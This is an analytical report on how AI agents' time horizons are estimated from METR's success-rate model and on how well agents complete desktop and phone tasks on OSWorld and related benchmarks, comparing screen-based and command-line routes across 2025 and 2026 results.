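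METR stresses that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, and that agents usually finish them several times faster than people. The people METR times are skilled but new to the project, so someone who knew the project might need much less than two hours. An agent's chance of success on a particular task near its horizon can also be far from even. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

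### Turning success rates into horizons

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the agent's horizon and $t$ is the time the task takes people. The slope, $\beta$, sets how much harder tasks become each time their length doubles. The last term, $c$, is the chance of guessing the right answer, which is 0 for a task like fixing a bug and 0.25 for a question with four options. When a task's length equals the agent's horizon, the fraction equals one half, so the agent succeeds 50% of the time if it can't guess and 62.5% of the time on four-option questions.

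With a slope of 0.6, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. If the slope were 0, the agent's success rate would not depend on task length, and it would have no horizon.

Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people 96 minutes, guessing is impossible, and an agent solves 40% of the tasks. The odds of success are 0.4 to 0.6, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is −0.405. Solving the formula for the horizon gives

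$$h = 96 \times 2^{-0.405/\beta}$$

A slope of 0.6 makes the horizon about 60 minutes, while a slope of 0.3 makes it about 38. The difference is small because 40% is close to 50%. If the agent had solved only 5% of the tasks, the horizons would have been about three minutes and six seconds, respectively. Someone who knows only an agent's overall score therefore has to guess the slope, and a wrong guess distorts the horizon estimate most when the tasks are much too hard or much too easy for the agent.

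The slope also matters to anyone who needs an agent to succeed more than half the time. The tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time are a fifth as long as its 50% horizon if the slope is 0.6, and about one twenty-fifth as long if it is 0.3. In 2025, Epoch AI noted that the best agents' horizon in software was about an hour at 50% reliability but about 15 minutes at 80%. A simple extrapolation to 99% gave less than a minute, though METR would need many more tasks to measure that properly.

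### Nine benchmarks in 2025

METR ran few new tests for its July 2025 cross-domain study. It combined published scores on nine benchmarks with estimates of how long the tasks take people. When a benchmark had scores for individual tasks, or for groups of easy, medium and hard tasks, METR could find the horizon and slope that best fitted the results.

Other benchmarks had only an overall score, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own software tasks. It then searched for the horizon at which the formula, averaged over all the task lengths, matched the agent's score. METR used this method to estimate the horizon for visual computer use from OSWorld, a benchmark of short tasks on a desktop computer.

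METR checked this shortcut on benchmarks where it had fuller data. On its own software tasks, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, the true slope was much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut made progress look faster than it was.

Many of the human times were rough. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the study, tried 28 contest maths problems with a timer and solved 24. For the programming problems, Kwa used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for the three levels of difficulty, based on typical times from preparing for job interviews. For OSWorld, METR divided the length of demonstrations by people's 72% success rate, because length alone understates the difficulty of a task that people often fail.

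For software, contest maths and science questions, the horizons were between about 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, with a similar doubling time. METR put visual computer use about two years behind, which fits the other figures, since a fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months each.

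Agents' difficulty with seeing the screen and clicking accurately may explain part of the gap. OSWorld reports inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of the failures sampled. However, agents' horizons were also about 50 times shorter on WebArena, where they could read web pages as text.

In these results, software horizons are a better guide to how fast horizons grow in other domains than to how long they are. In 2025, an hour-long horizon in software was almost no help in judging whether an agent could take over an hour of clicking through forms. But there was some support for forecasting that both horizons would double about three times in the next year.

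### Driving, video and chess

Self-driving cars improved much more slowly. METR used reports from Tesla drivers of how far their cars travelled between disengagements, when the driver takes over, and converted the distances into minutes. If takeovers happen at a constant average rate, with a mean of $k$ minutes between them, the chance of driving for $t$ minutes without one is $e^{-t/k}$. That chance falls to one half at

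$$t = k \ln 2 \approx 0.69k$$

A car that averaged an hour between takeovers would have a horizon of about 42 minutes. Tesla's horizon grew by roughly 50% a year, or about 0.6 doublings. By comparison, a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

The figure for Tesla may be a poor guide to self-driving in general. Drivers may switch the system on only where they trust it, and METR thought Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead. The comparison still shows that AI systems' time horizons don't automatically double every few months. But it is weak evidence about transfer from coding, because a driving system is very different from a language-model agent.

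Video understanding didn't fit the method at all. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that decline would give the model a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But a question about an hour-long film may need only a few steps, such as finding two scenes and comparing them, and a person could answer it in much less than an hour by fast-forwarding.

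METR then counted only the parts of each video that a viewer would need to see, but GPT-4o-mini's success still hardly depended on length. METR considers a horizon too weak to mean much when the slope relating success to length is below 0.25, so it left video out of the main comparison. Software benchmarks can have a related problem. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it, although expensive jobs presumably take longer.

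An AI system can also have a long horizon in one field and very short ones elsewhere. Epoch AI cites a speculative calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, which suggests that chess programs already had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. Those programs could only play chess, and today's language models are far more general, but the example shows why a horizon should be stated for a specific domain.

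### How far to trust the levels and the rates

Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect time horizons much more than doubling times. If METR had overestimated the length of every OSWorld task by a factor of three, every horizon for computer use would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found this pattern in a reanalysis of METR's software data. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

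So the gap of 40 to 100 times for computer use could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The finding of similar growth is more reliable, but it could still be skewed by errors that grow with task length and by the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of software tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made growth in software look faster.

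METR's choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. Nearly all benchmarks are easy to score and therefore easy to train for, and people may tend to create them in fields where they expect progress soon. Either would make progress look more uniform than it is. METR notes that the benchmarks leave out most of the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It also had almost no data on fields where agents were weak, so it couldn't tell whether performance in such fields usually catches up or stagnates.

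### From 2025 to late 2026

Software horizons have kept growing quickly. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because METR had few tasks that long. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more as agents run out of hard tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

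METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes much longer tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR also set some tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

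METR maintains that growth in other domains is similarly exponential, but that horizons across all economically valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. It still cites the 2025 study as evidence for this.

Newer scores allow an updated estimate for computer use. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 tasks with a median length of about 96 minutes. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them. The same model completed 83.5% of the tasks in a revised version of the original OSWorld, where the median was about two minutes. These two scores are enough to solve for the slope and the horizon. If every task took its benchmark's median time, the slope would be 0.53 and the horizon about 17 minutes.

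That slope is close to the 0.6 METR assumed. In 2025, when the best agents scored just over 40% on the original OSWorld, the same calculation would have given a horizon of a little over a minute. The horizon for computer use therefore doubled between three and four times in roughly a year, about as fast as the horizon for software.

The gap in task length between software and computer use also seems to have persisted. Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in software is about 40 times as long as the 17 minutes in computer use, or between 20 and 240 times given the uncertainty in the 12 hours. Opus 4.8 is a newer model, so its own gap may be larger. On this evidence, the tasks agents can complete are still much shorter in computer use than in software, but their length is growing at a similar rate, as it was in 2025.

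This is only a rough calculation. The newer benchmark's tasks are harder in ways other than length. For example, an email may arrive halfway through a job and change what the agent has to do. Some tasks that people find easy are also hard for agents. XLANG Lab and its collaborators conclude that trends in time horizons carry over only partly to this kind of work.

The similar growth rates may also reflect different amounts of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 software tasks without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. An agent can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although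 both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of computer use, its horizon has recently been growing through the range where gains are easiest, and the next tenfold increase could take much longer.

The length of tasks that AI systems can complete can differ widely even within technical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's results with the length of tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time in research inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the METR figures from models' general capability scores. But they are nearly as large as the gap between software and computer use, which suggests that the messiness of real work may matter as much as its subject.

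### When longer tasks are barely harder

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on other occupations in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started with the US Department of Labor's list of tasks in each occupation and kept those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They collected realistic examples of more than 6,000 of these tasks and had 41 models answer them. People with relevant work experience estimated how long each task would take a person, then graded the replies from 1 to 9. A grade of 7 meant the reply was just good enough for a manager to accept without edits. About 60% of replies scored 7 or higher.

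Longer tasks were only slightly harder. The table compares the curve from this study with the curve for an imaginary agent that has a one-hour horizon and METR's usual slope:

| Time the task takes people | Imaginary agent, slope 0.6 | Replies that workers would accept unedited |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 88% | 69% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 12% | 57% |

With the steep curve, progress resembles the crashing wave in the study's title. The agent goes from failing most ten-hour tasks to completing half of them as its horizon reaches ten hours. Progress with the flat curve is more like a rising tide, with success rates improving a little on tasks of every length.

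The flat curve has a slope of only 0.08 per doubling, about a third of the minimum METR required, so a horizon calculated from it makes little sense. The average model's horizon is about 100 hours if every acceptable reply counts as a success, 2.6 hours if replies must be at least as good as an average worker's, and a fifth of a second if they must be better.

When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data the same way as their own, METR's slope was four times as steep. It stayed steep after they removed the shortest tasks. Errors in workers' time estimates couldn't easily explain the difference either, because the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. They suspect the difference comes from the tasks, since a software problem often has a definite solution while a typical office task has many acceptable ones.

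The set-up may also have made long tasks easier. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the researchers asked for no more than 700 words. A job that takes an engineer 20 hours may take that long because the engineer has to find documents, question colleagues and test a design. A model that receives the findings and writes a page about them has done only part of that job. Epoch AI similarly points out that an email replying to a job offer takes minutes to write, but the writer has to know whether the person who received the offer wants the job.

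Software had no lead in this study. Mertens and colleagues report these results for some of the occupational groups:

| Occupational group | Replies acceptable without edits | Average task length |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
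| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

The models wrote a single reply and couldn't run code, read an error and try again, as coding agents do. The computing tasks were also several times longer than the administrative ones. The table therefore doesn't show that agents are as good at administration as at programming. It is better evidence that language models know a fair amount about many occupations than that they can complete long jobs in them.

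The study is more informative about how fast models are improving. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% to more than 70% on tasks that take people an hour and a half. Across tasks from five minutes to 24 hours long, success rates rose by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points a year. With a few exceptions, newer models improved by similar amounts in different occupational groups. Performance therefore rose together across a much wider range of work than METR's benchmarks covered, although developers may have paid for training in many of those occupations.

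By METR's measure, the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which appears even faster than in software. But the curve is so flat that this length doubles when success on a task rises from just 60% to 62%. With a slope of 0.6, success would have to rise from 60% to about 73%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by changes in success rates.

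## How well do agents operate graphical interfaces?

By August 2026, agents could do short desktop chores more reliably than the college students who set the human baseline. They were much weaker at jobs that take a person an hour or two. In the latest results that give no credit for partly finished jobs, the best agent completed about 42%. Developers had by then trained their models heavily on graphical interfaces, so this progress is weak evidence that coding practice helps agents operate them.

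Graphical work is a hard test of transfer because it needs skills that an agent hardly uses in a terminal. An agent can save a file from the command line by typing the file's name, but to save it with a mouse, it has to find the right icon in a picture of the screen and give the coordinates of a point inside it. Researchers call this skill visual grounding. If the agent misses by a few pixels, it may click the wrong icon and print the file instead of saving it.

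The screen can also change on its own, as when a page finishes loading or a message pops up. Mistakes are harder to notice too, because a misplaced click may open the wrong menu or do nothing, whereas a mistyped command usually produces an error message.

Like a coding agent, a GUI agent (one that works through screenshots, mouse and keyboard) has to plan, remember its instructions and check the result. Training on coding tasks could plausibly help with these parts of the task.

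### Two-minute chores

The best-known test is XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, which appeared in April 2024. It has 369 tasks on a Linux computer, using programs such as the Chrome browser, the image editor GIMP and the office suite LibreOffice. One task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, and another is to fill the background of an image with green. About a third of the tasks involve more than one program, according to a review by Epoch AI, and most need fewer than ten clicks, keystrokes or text entries. About 8% are impossible, and the agent is supposed to report that they can't be done.

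When the agent stops, a program checks whether the computer is in the required state, often by looking at a single file. It doesn't check how the agent got there. An agent can do some of the tasks entirely from a terminal, which the next section discusses.

The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, taking a median of about two minutes per task. The best model in 2024 completed 12.24%. XLANG Lab found that models struggled mainly with visual grounding and with knowing how the programs worked.

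Yutori, a company that makes computer-use agents, publishes a copy of the official results for a revised version of the benchmark. These scores from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) are for models that worked from the screen alone, with up to 100 steps per task:

| Date of test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
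| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Models on this list first outscored the students in April 2026. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4%. More recent launch pages from OpenAI and Anthropic give results for the benchmark's successor instead.

An agent's score depends on how many steps it is allowed to take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100, so comparing scores from different years means little unless the step limits match.

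The tasks have changed as well. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking them before release but still collected about 300 reported problems, which led to a major revision in July 2025. Epoch AI found that XLANG Lab had changed the instructions for another 10% of tasks since then. Fixing broken tasks can raise scores without any improvement in the agents, so the 12.24% from 2024 is not strictly comparable with the later scores.

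Many instructions are also ambiguous. For example, an instruction to align a textbox to the right could mean moving the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether a reasonable person could work out the intended meaning. About 10% of tasks depend on live websites, which can change. One task checks for particular elements on a TripAdvisor page and would become unsolvable if TripAdvisor reorganised the page.

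Epoch AI judged that serious errors invalidated about another 10% of tasks, though some tasks may have more than one of these problems. Such errors matter more as scores rise, and Fable 5 failed only 14% of the tasks. Some errors make a task too easy. For example, a task about zooming out of a spreadsheet accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable size. The errors therefore don't set a firm ceiling on scores, and one system that could also run code has reached 90.2%. But a difference of two or three points between leading models could easily come from faulty tasks.

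Human checking supports this. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 recorded failures on OSWorld and concluded that ten were not the agent's fault. In eight cases the checking program had rejected an acceptable solution, and in two the task was broken. One broken task was to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. The study covered only failures, so it can't show how often the benchmark gives credit for bad work.

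An agent that passes the human baseline can usually complete short, realistic tasks in common free software, but it isn't necessarily better than an experienced office worker. Epoch AI suspects that on the longer tasks, the students who set the baseline spent much of their time learning unfamiliar programs. It also assumes that some of their failures came from low motivation, ambiguous instructions or invalid tasks. Someone who edits images every day would probably have scored higher.

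Checking only the final state can also miss errors made during a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) describes a version of OSWorld that divides about 300 tasks into more than 2,800 smaller goals and grades each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The main types of failure included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current goal, so even recent models still make basic mistakes.

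### Jobs that take an hour and a half

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, tests agents on the much longer tasks described earlier. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's guide, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, recover the employee's details from an earlier report, and then fill in a form on an old web portal. It also has to ask the user, played by another language model, about an inconsistency in the evidence.

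Each task has about 27 checks. The partial score is the average share of the credit an agent earns, while the strict score counts only tasks that pass every check. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%, as *OSWorld 2.0* reports, alongside the strict score of 20.6% mentioned earlier. Since a finished task earns full credit, its average credit on the tasks it failed to finish was

$$\frac{0.548 - 0.206}{1 - 0.206} \approx 0.43$$

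An expense claim that is 43% right may save somebody a little time, but they first have to find out which 43%.

More computing helped only modestly. Opus 4.8 produced about six times as much text per task as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but its partial score was just 5 points higher and its strict score nearly 8 points higher. Long tasks were especially difficult. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take longer than 163 minutes.

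Scores have risen quickly since then. The August strict scores in the next table come from Vellum, a software company that reproduced Anthropic's results. The other recent figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which give only partial scores, on the tasks that work without an internet connection:

| Model | Version of the tasks | Strict score | Partial score |
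|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | June | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August, offline tasks | Not given | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline tasks | Not given | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline tasks | Not given | 89.3% |

Some of this rise comes from changes to the test. OpenAI notes that Anthropic's figures for the August version are based on modified tasks and grading. With the official settings and only the offline tasks, Opus 5 had a partial score of 70.2% instead of 75.4%. GPT-6 Astra gained 7 points from the move to version 2.1 alone, and Fable 5.1 gained nearly 6, reaching 83.5%. Fable 5.2 is therefore about 6 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on that version, not the 11 points the table might suggest.

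The partial score of 89.3% is also consistent with a wide range of strict scores. If Fable 5.2 earned 62% of the credit on its unfinished tasks, as Fable 5.1 did on the August version, it finished about 72% of all tasks. If it earned 80%, it finished fewer than half.

Even so, the strict score doubled between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, which is probably too large a gain to come only from the changed tests. The rough method that gave Opus 4.8 a time horizon of 17 minutes in computer use would give Fable 5.1 about an hour.

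### Why agents leave jobs unfinished

OSWorld 2.0 studied recordings of the models available in June and concluded that basic control of the mouse and keyboard was no longer the main problem. In a purchasing task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget, but the agent kept following the old rules. In the expense task, agents lost exact amounts they had collected early on, or submitted the form without checking that every field was right.

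Specialist software caused a different kind of failure. One agent read the dimensions of a support bracket from an engineering drawing and modeled it in FreeCAD, a design program. The bracket looked right but had the wrong geometry. An agent can make this mistake even if it knows where every button in FreeCAD is. Dong and colleagues similarly argue that better visual grounding doesn't by itself make an agent competent at professional work.

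Some failures did come from the screen itself. On a travel site, an advertisement drifted across the page. The agent clicked where its screenshot showed the close button, but by then the button had moved. People deal with this without thinking. Working in a terminal does little to prepare an agent for it, since text a command has printed usually stays where it is.

Agents also spent less than 7% of their activity on recovery and repair combined, although many failed tasks contained errors that the agents could have corrected.

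The finding that agents struggle with some tasks people find easy is based on little evidence. In *OSWorld 2.0*, only 11% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were easy for agents, and 44% were hard. Those percentages are consistent with a group of nine tasks, which would mean one was easy and four were hard.

Planning and checking seem to matter more than clicking in other tests too. Dong and colleagues classified 122 genuine failures from five benchmarks of web and desktop tasks. Agents failed more often because they planned badly, or didn't check results or react to what was on the screen, than because they failed to carry out a sound plan.

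Long coding jobs also require agents to keep track of requirements and check the result. As visual grounding improves, lapses in these shared habits should account for more of the remaining failures, so transfer from coding could help more. Habits could also transfer in the other direction, from other work to coding. After Surge AI trained a model on office tasks, the model began to test its code more often.

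### Training on screens

Results from July 2025 provide a rare separate look at programming skill and skill at operating interfaces. OpenAI's o3, a general model that was strong at programming, scored 23.0% on OSWorld from the screen alone. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that was far weaker at programming but specially trained in computer use, scored 27.4%. When researchers paired o3 with Jedi-7B, a small model trained to locate things on a screen, the pair scored 51.0%. All three systems could take up to 100 steps per task.

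Apparently o3 could work out what to do on many tasks but couldn't point to the right place on the screen. Its general training, including on code, had given it useful planning skills, but these helped much less without specific training in visual grounding. The combination of o3 and a small grounding model used a different harness from o3 alone, which may explain some of the gain. Researchers could test directly for transfer from coding by pairing the same grounding model with versions of one model from before and after coding practice, then comparing how well each pair plans desktop tasks.

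Developers have since trained agents to use computers on a very large scale. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes how a team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent on phones, desktop computers, websites and online research. The team used more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps to record examples and for reinforcement learning. It could also run about 10,000 simulated environments at once. Practice runs could exceed 100 steps, and automatic checks guided the learning.

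The training system favoured tasks the model sometimes completed, and replaced those it had mastered with harder ones. This reduces the wasted practice described earlier. Other agents wrote new tasks, studied the failures and proposed what to practise next, while people mainly supervised.

The finished agent scored 79.5% on the revised OSWorld, where it could use a command line as well as the screen. On OSWorld 2.0 it had a strict score of 13.9% and a partial score of 40.0%. It did best on phone tasks, scoring 82.1% on the MobileWorld benchmark, compared with 70.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 67.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. On Alibaba's own test with real phones, its lead over those two models was smaller, about 7 points.

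Holo3-35B-A3B, from the French company H Company, is another example. Yutori lists it as a specialised model, meaning its developer trained it specifically to operate computers. It scored 80.4% in April 2026, while Kimi K2.6, a general model with a result from the same day, scored 73.1%. These cases show that a developer can get a high score by concentrating on graphical work, but not how much code in the specialised models' earlier training contributed to their scores.

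Skill with one graphical interface only partly transfers to another. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* warns that agents that do well on simulated phones often fail on real ones, where they meet interruptions, permission requests and unfamiliar layouts. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which adding training data from a second operating system improved an agent's performance on the first. But an agent trained on only one of the systems did worse on the other than an agent trained on that other system. An agent probably loses more skill when moving from a terminal to a desktop than when moving from one desktop to another.

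The largest American developers reveal less about their training. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra combines better computer use with "targeted training for professional environments", but doesn't say how much of this training it received. Astra's results suggest that visual grounding improved a great deal. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find a target in crowded screenshots of professional software, it scored 92.7%, up from its predecessor's 76.9%. Coding scores rose unevenly over the same period, by 1.4 points on a benchmark of large software changes and 20.6 points on a benchmark of terminal work.

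Models with better coding scores don't always operate computers better. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by about 9 and 10 points on two coding benchmarks, but its partial score on OSWorld 2.1 was 4 points lower. This is weak evidence about whether coding gains transfer, because it covers only one pair of models and the companies may have put different amounts of effort into computer use.

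Developers were paying for practice in both coding and graphical work, so the rise in OSWorld scores can't show whether one helped the other. Coding practice may well have helped indirectly, by improving planning. A model that plans well will complete more of its early attempts at a desktop task, earn more rewards and so learn faster from the same practice. Coding practice could then speed up progress on graphical work and still be nearly useless without practice on phones and simulated desktops.

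## How much computer use can a coding agent do without the screen?

One OSWorld task opens a spreadsheet and asks the agent to fill every blank cell in the range B1:E30 with the value in the cell above it. An agent working through the screen might look for a blank among the 120 cells, copy the cell above, paste it into the blank, and repeat this down the sheet. A CLI agent, which types commands and runs scripts, has to find out which file is open. It can then do the rest with a few lines of Python:

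```
for row in range(2, 31):
    for column in "BCDE":
        if sheet[f"{column}{row}"].value is None:
            sheet[f"{column}{row}"] = sheet[f"{column}{row - 1}"].value
```

The script works from top to bottom, so consecutive blanks are all filled with the last value above them. Three thousand rows would take hardly any more work than thirty. Either agent can pass, because OSWorld checks only the result.

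Epoch AI estimated that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that in a further 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and scripts. Some of the tasks specify the command line, such as one about force-quitting a frozen word processor, while others allow it, such as installing an extension in a code editor, which takes one command.

Agents sometimes use code instead of the graphical interface even when they have no tool for running it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets in a harness without such a tool. Scores for agents given only the screen may therefore partly reflect coding skill, and some of the rise in those scores may come from better coding.

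### Coding agents on OSWorld

*Towards Universal Digital Agents*, a blog post from May 2026, describes a direct test. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports results for two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, running inside OSWorld's virtual computers. They received the usual task instructions but no added system for controlling the screen:

| Model | Using the screen | As a coding agent | As a coding agent, after an audit |
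|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

On OSWorld's own checks, each model scored about two-thirds as high with a programmer's tools as with the screen. The audited scores are higher, presumably because the audit credited acceptable work that the checks had marked as failed.

Such mistakes are to be expected, because an application supplies default names and settings when someone works through its menus, and a CLI agent has to reproduce them itself. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CLI agents that created the right objects but failed the checks because of a wrong default, though a person might have been happy with some of that work.

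A script can also cause a real failure if it edits a file that is still open in an application. The user may see the old version, and saving it may wipe out the change. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a run in which a leftover copy of a program would have overwritten a new chart in this way.

The main problem with the audit is that the post gives audited scores only for the coding agents. OSWorld's checks also reject good work by screen agents. Dong and colleagues, in the study of recorded failures described earlier, decided that ten of 57 were not the agent's fault. If the same share applied to GPT-5.5's failures with the screen, its score would be

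$$78.7 + 21.3 \times \frac{10}{57} \approx 82.4$$

The gap between the two routes would then be about 11 points, compared with 25 before the audit and 7 with only the coding agent's score corrected. The audit also seems to have overturned nearly 40% of Codex's failures, more than twice the share in Dong and colleagues' sample. Those reversals could be right if people wrote the checks with mouse users in mind, but a lenient auditor would produce the same result. Correcting the checks' mistakes is fair, but comparing corrected scores with uncorrected ones favours the coding agents.

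*WeaveBench* (2026) reports a fairer comparison. Both agents used GPT-5.5, and the same judge, also an AI agent, decided whether each result met the task's intent. The agent that never saw the screen did as well as the one that used it, in about half as many steps. The screenless agent could also control a web browser through an automation interface, which helped it with tasks that an agent limited to a plain terminal might not be able to do.

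Model judges make mistakes too. The one that Wei and colleagues tested disagreed with people on 25 of 120 desktop tasks, so a small difference between the two routes could have gone unnoticed. Still, both experiments suggest that OSWorld's checks understate what coding agents can do, and that by mid-2026 these agents could complete perhaps 70% of the benchmark's short tasks without the screen. Screen agents have improved since then, and Yutori lists a score of 86.0% for August.

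### Comparing the two routes

Wei and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 343 of their OpenComputer tasks with and without the screen. It completed 73.0% through the screen, averaging 622 seconds per task, and 67.2% with commands and scripts, averaging 141 seconds. Without the screen, it completed about 20 fewer tasks but was more than four times as fast. Part of the speed difference is specific to Sonnet, since GPT-5.4 completed 75.2% through the screen, averaging 288 seconds.

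The task selection favoured the command line, because the researchers had removed 19 of the 33 applications as unsuitable for it. If the CLI agent failed every task in the removed applications, it would complete about 23% of the full set of 1,000 tasks, compared with the 64.4% that Sonnet completed through the screen.

Zhou and colleagues gave both kinds of agent the same goals, starting conditions and final checks on 440 tasks in 18 applications. Their best screen agent completed 59.1% and their best CLI agent 48.2%, but the first used GPT-5.4 and the second GPT-5.5. Three models attempted the tasks by both routes, which allows a comparison with the model held fixed:

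| Model | Screen | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |

These gaps are much larger than the 6 points Wei and colleagues found for Sonnet. The most likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues made the CLI agents use ready-made commands for each application, from a toolkit called CLI-Anything, and didn't let them solve the tasks with their own code or edit files directly. Those commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. In a sample of 80 failures by the best CLI agent, the researchers attributed 93.8% to missing or faulty commands.

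The available commands mattered more than how visual a task looked. CLI agents could build a four-page diagram by creating its pages, shapes and connecting lines directly, while screen agents ran out of steps partway through. Every screen agent could add four chapter labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity, but every CLI agent failed because the commands didn't reliably save the labels in the project.

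Zhou and colleagues then had Codex extend and repair the commands until they could satisfy every check. With the new commands, Codex completed 69.3% of the tasks. This is an upper bound, because the repairs relied on the checks, which an agent doing real work wouldn't have. But it shows one way that coding skill can help with more tasks, since an agent that lacks a command may be able to write one.

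Coding agents can also operate phones. Android is based on Linux, and a developer tool lets a computer send it commands. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, gave coding agents this tool and general guidance from public documentation, but no additional training on phones. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 71.8% of the tasks on AndroidWorld and 51.9% on MobileWorld, two phone benchmarks. The best screen agent that the researchers ran themselves scored 69.3% and 43.2%.

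In Gu and colleagues' comparison, the screen agents used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while Claude Code used Opus, so Claude Code may have won simply because Opus is a stronger model. Claude Code's score is also well below the 82.1% that Alibaba's specialised agent later reached on MobileWorld.

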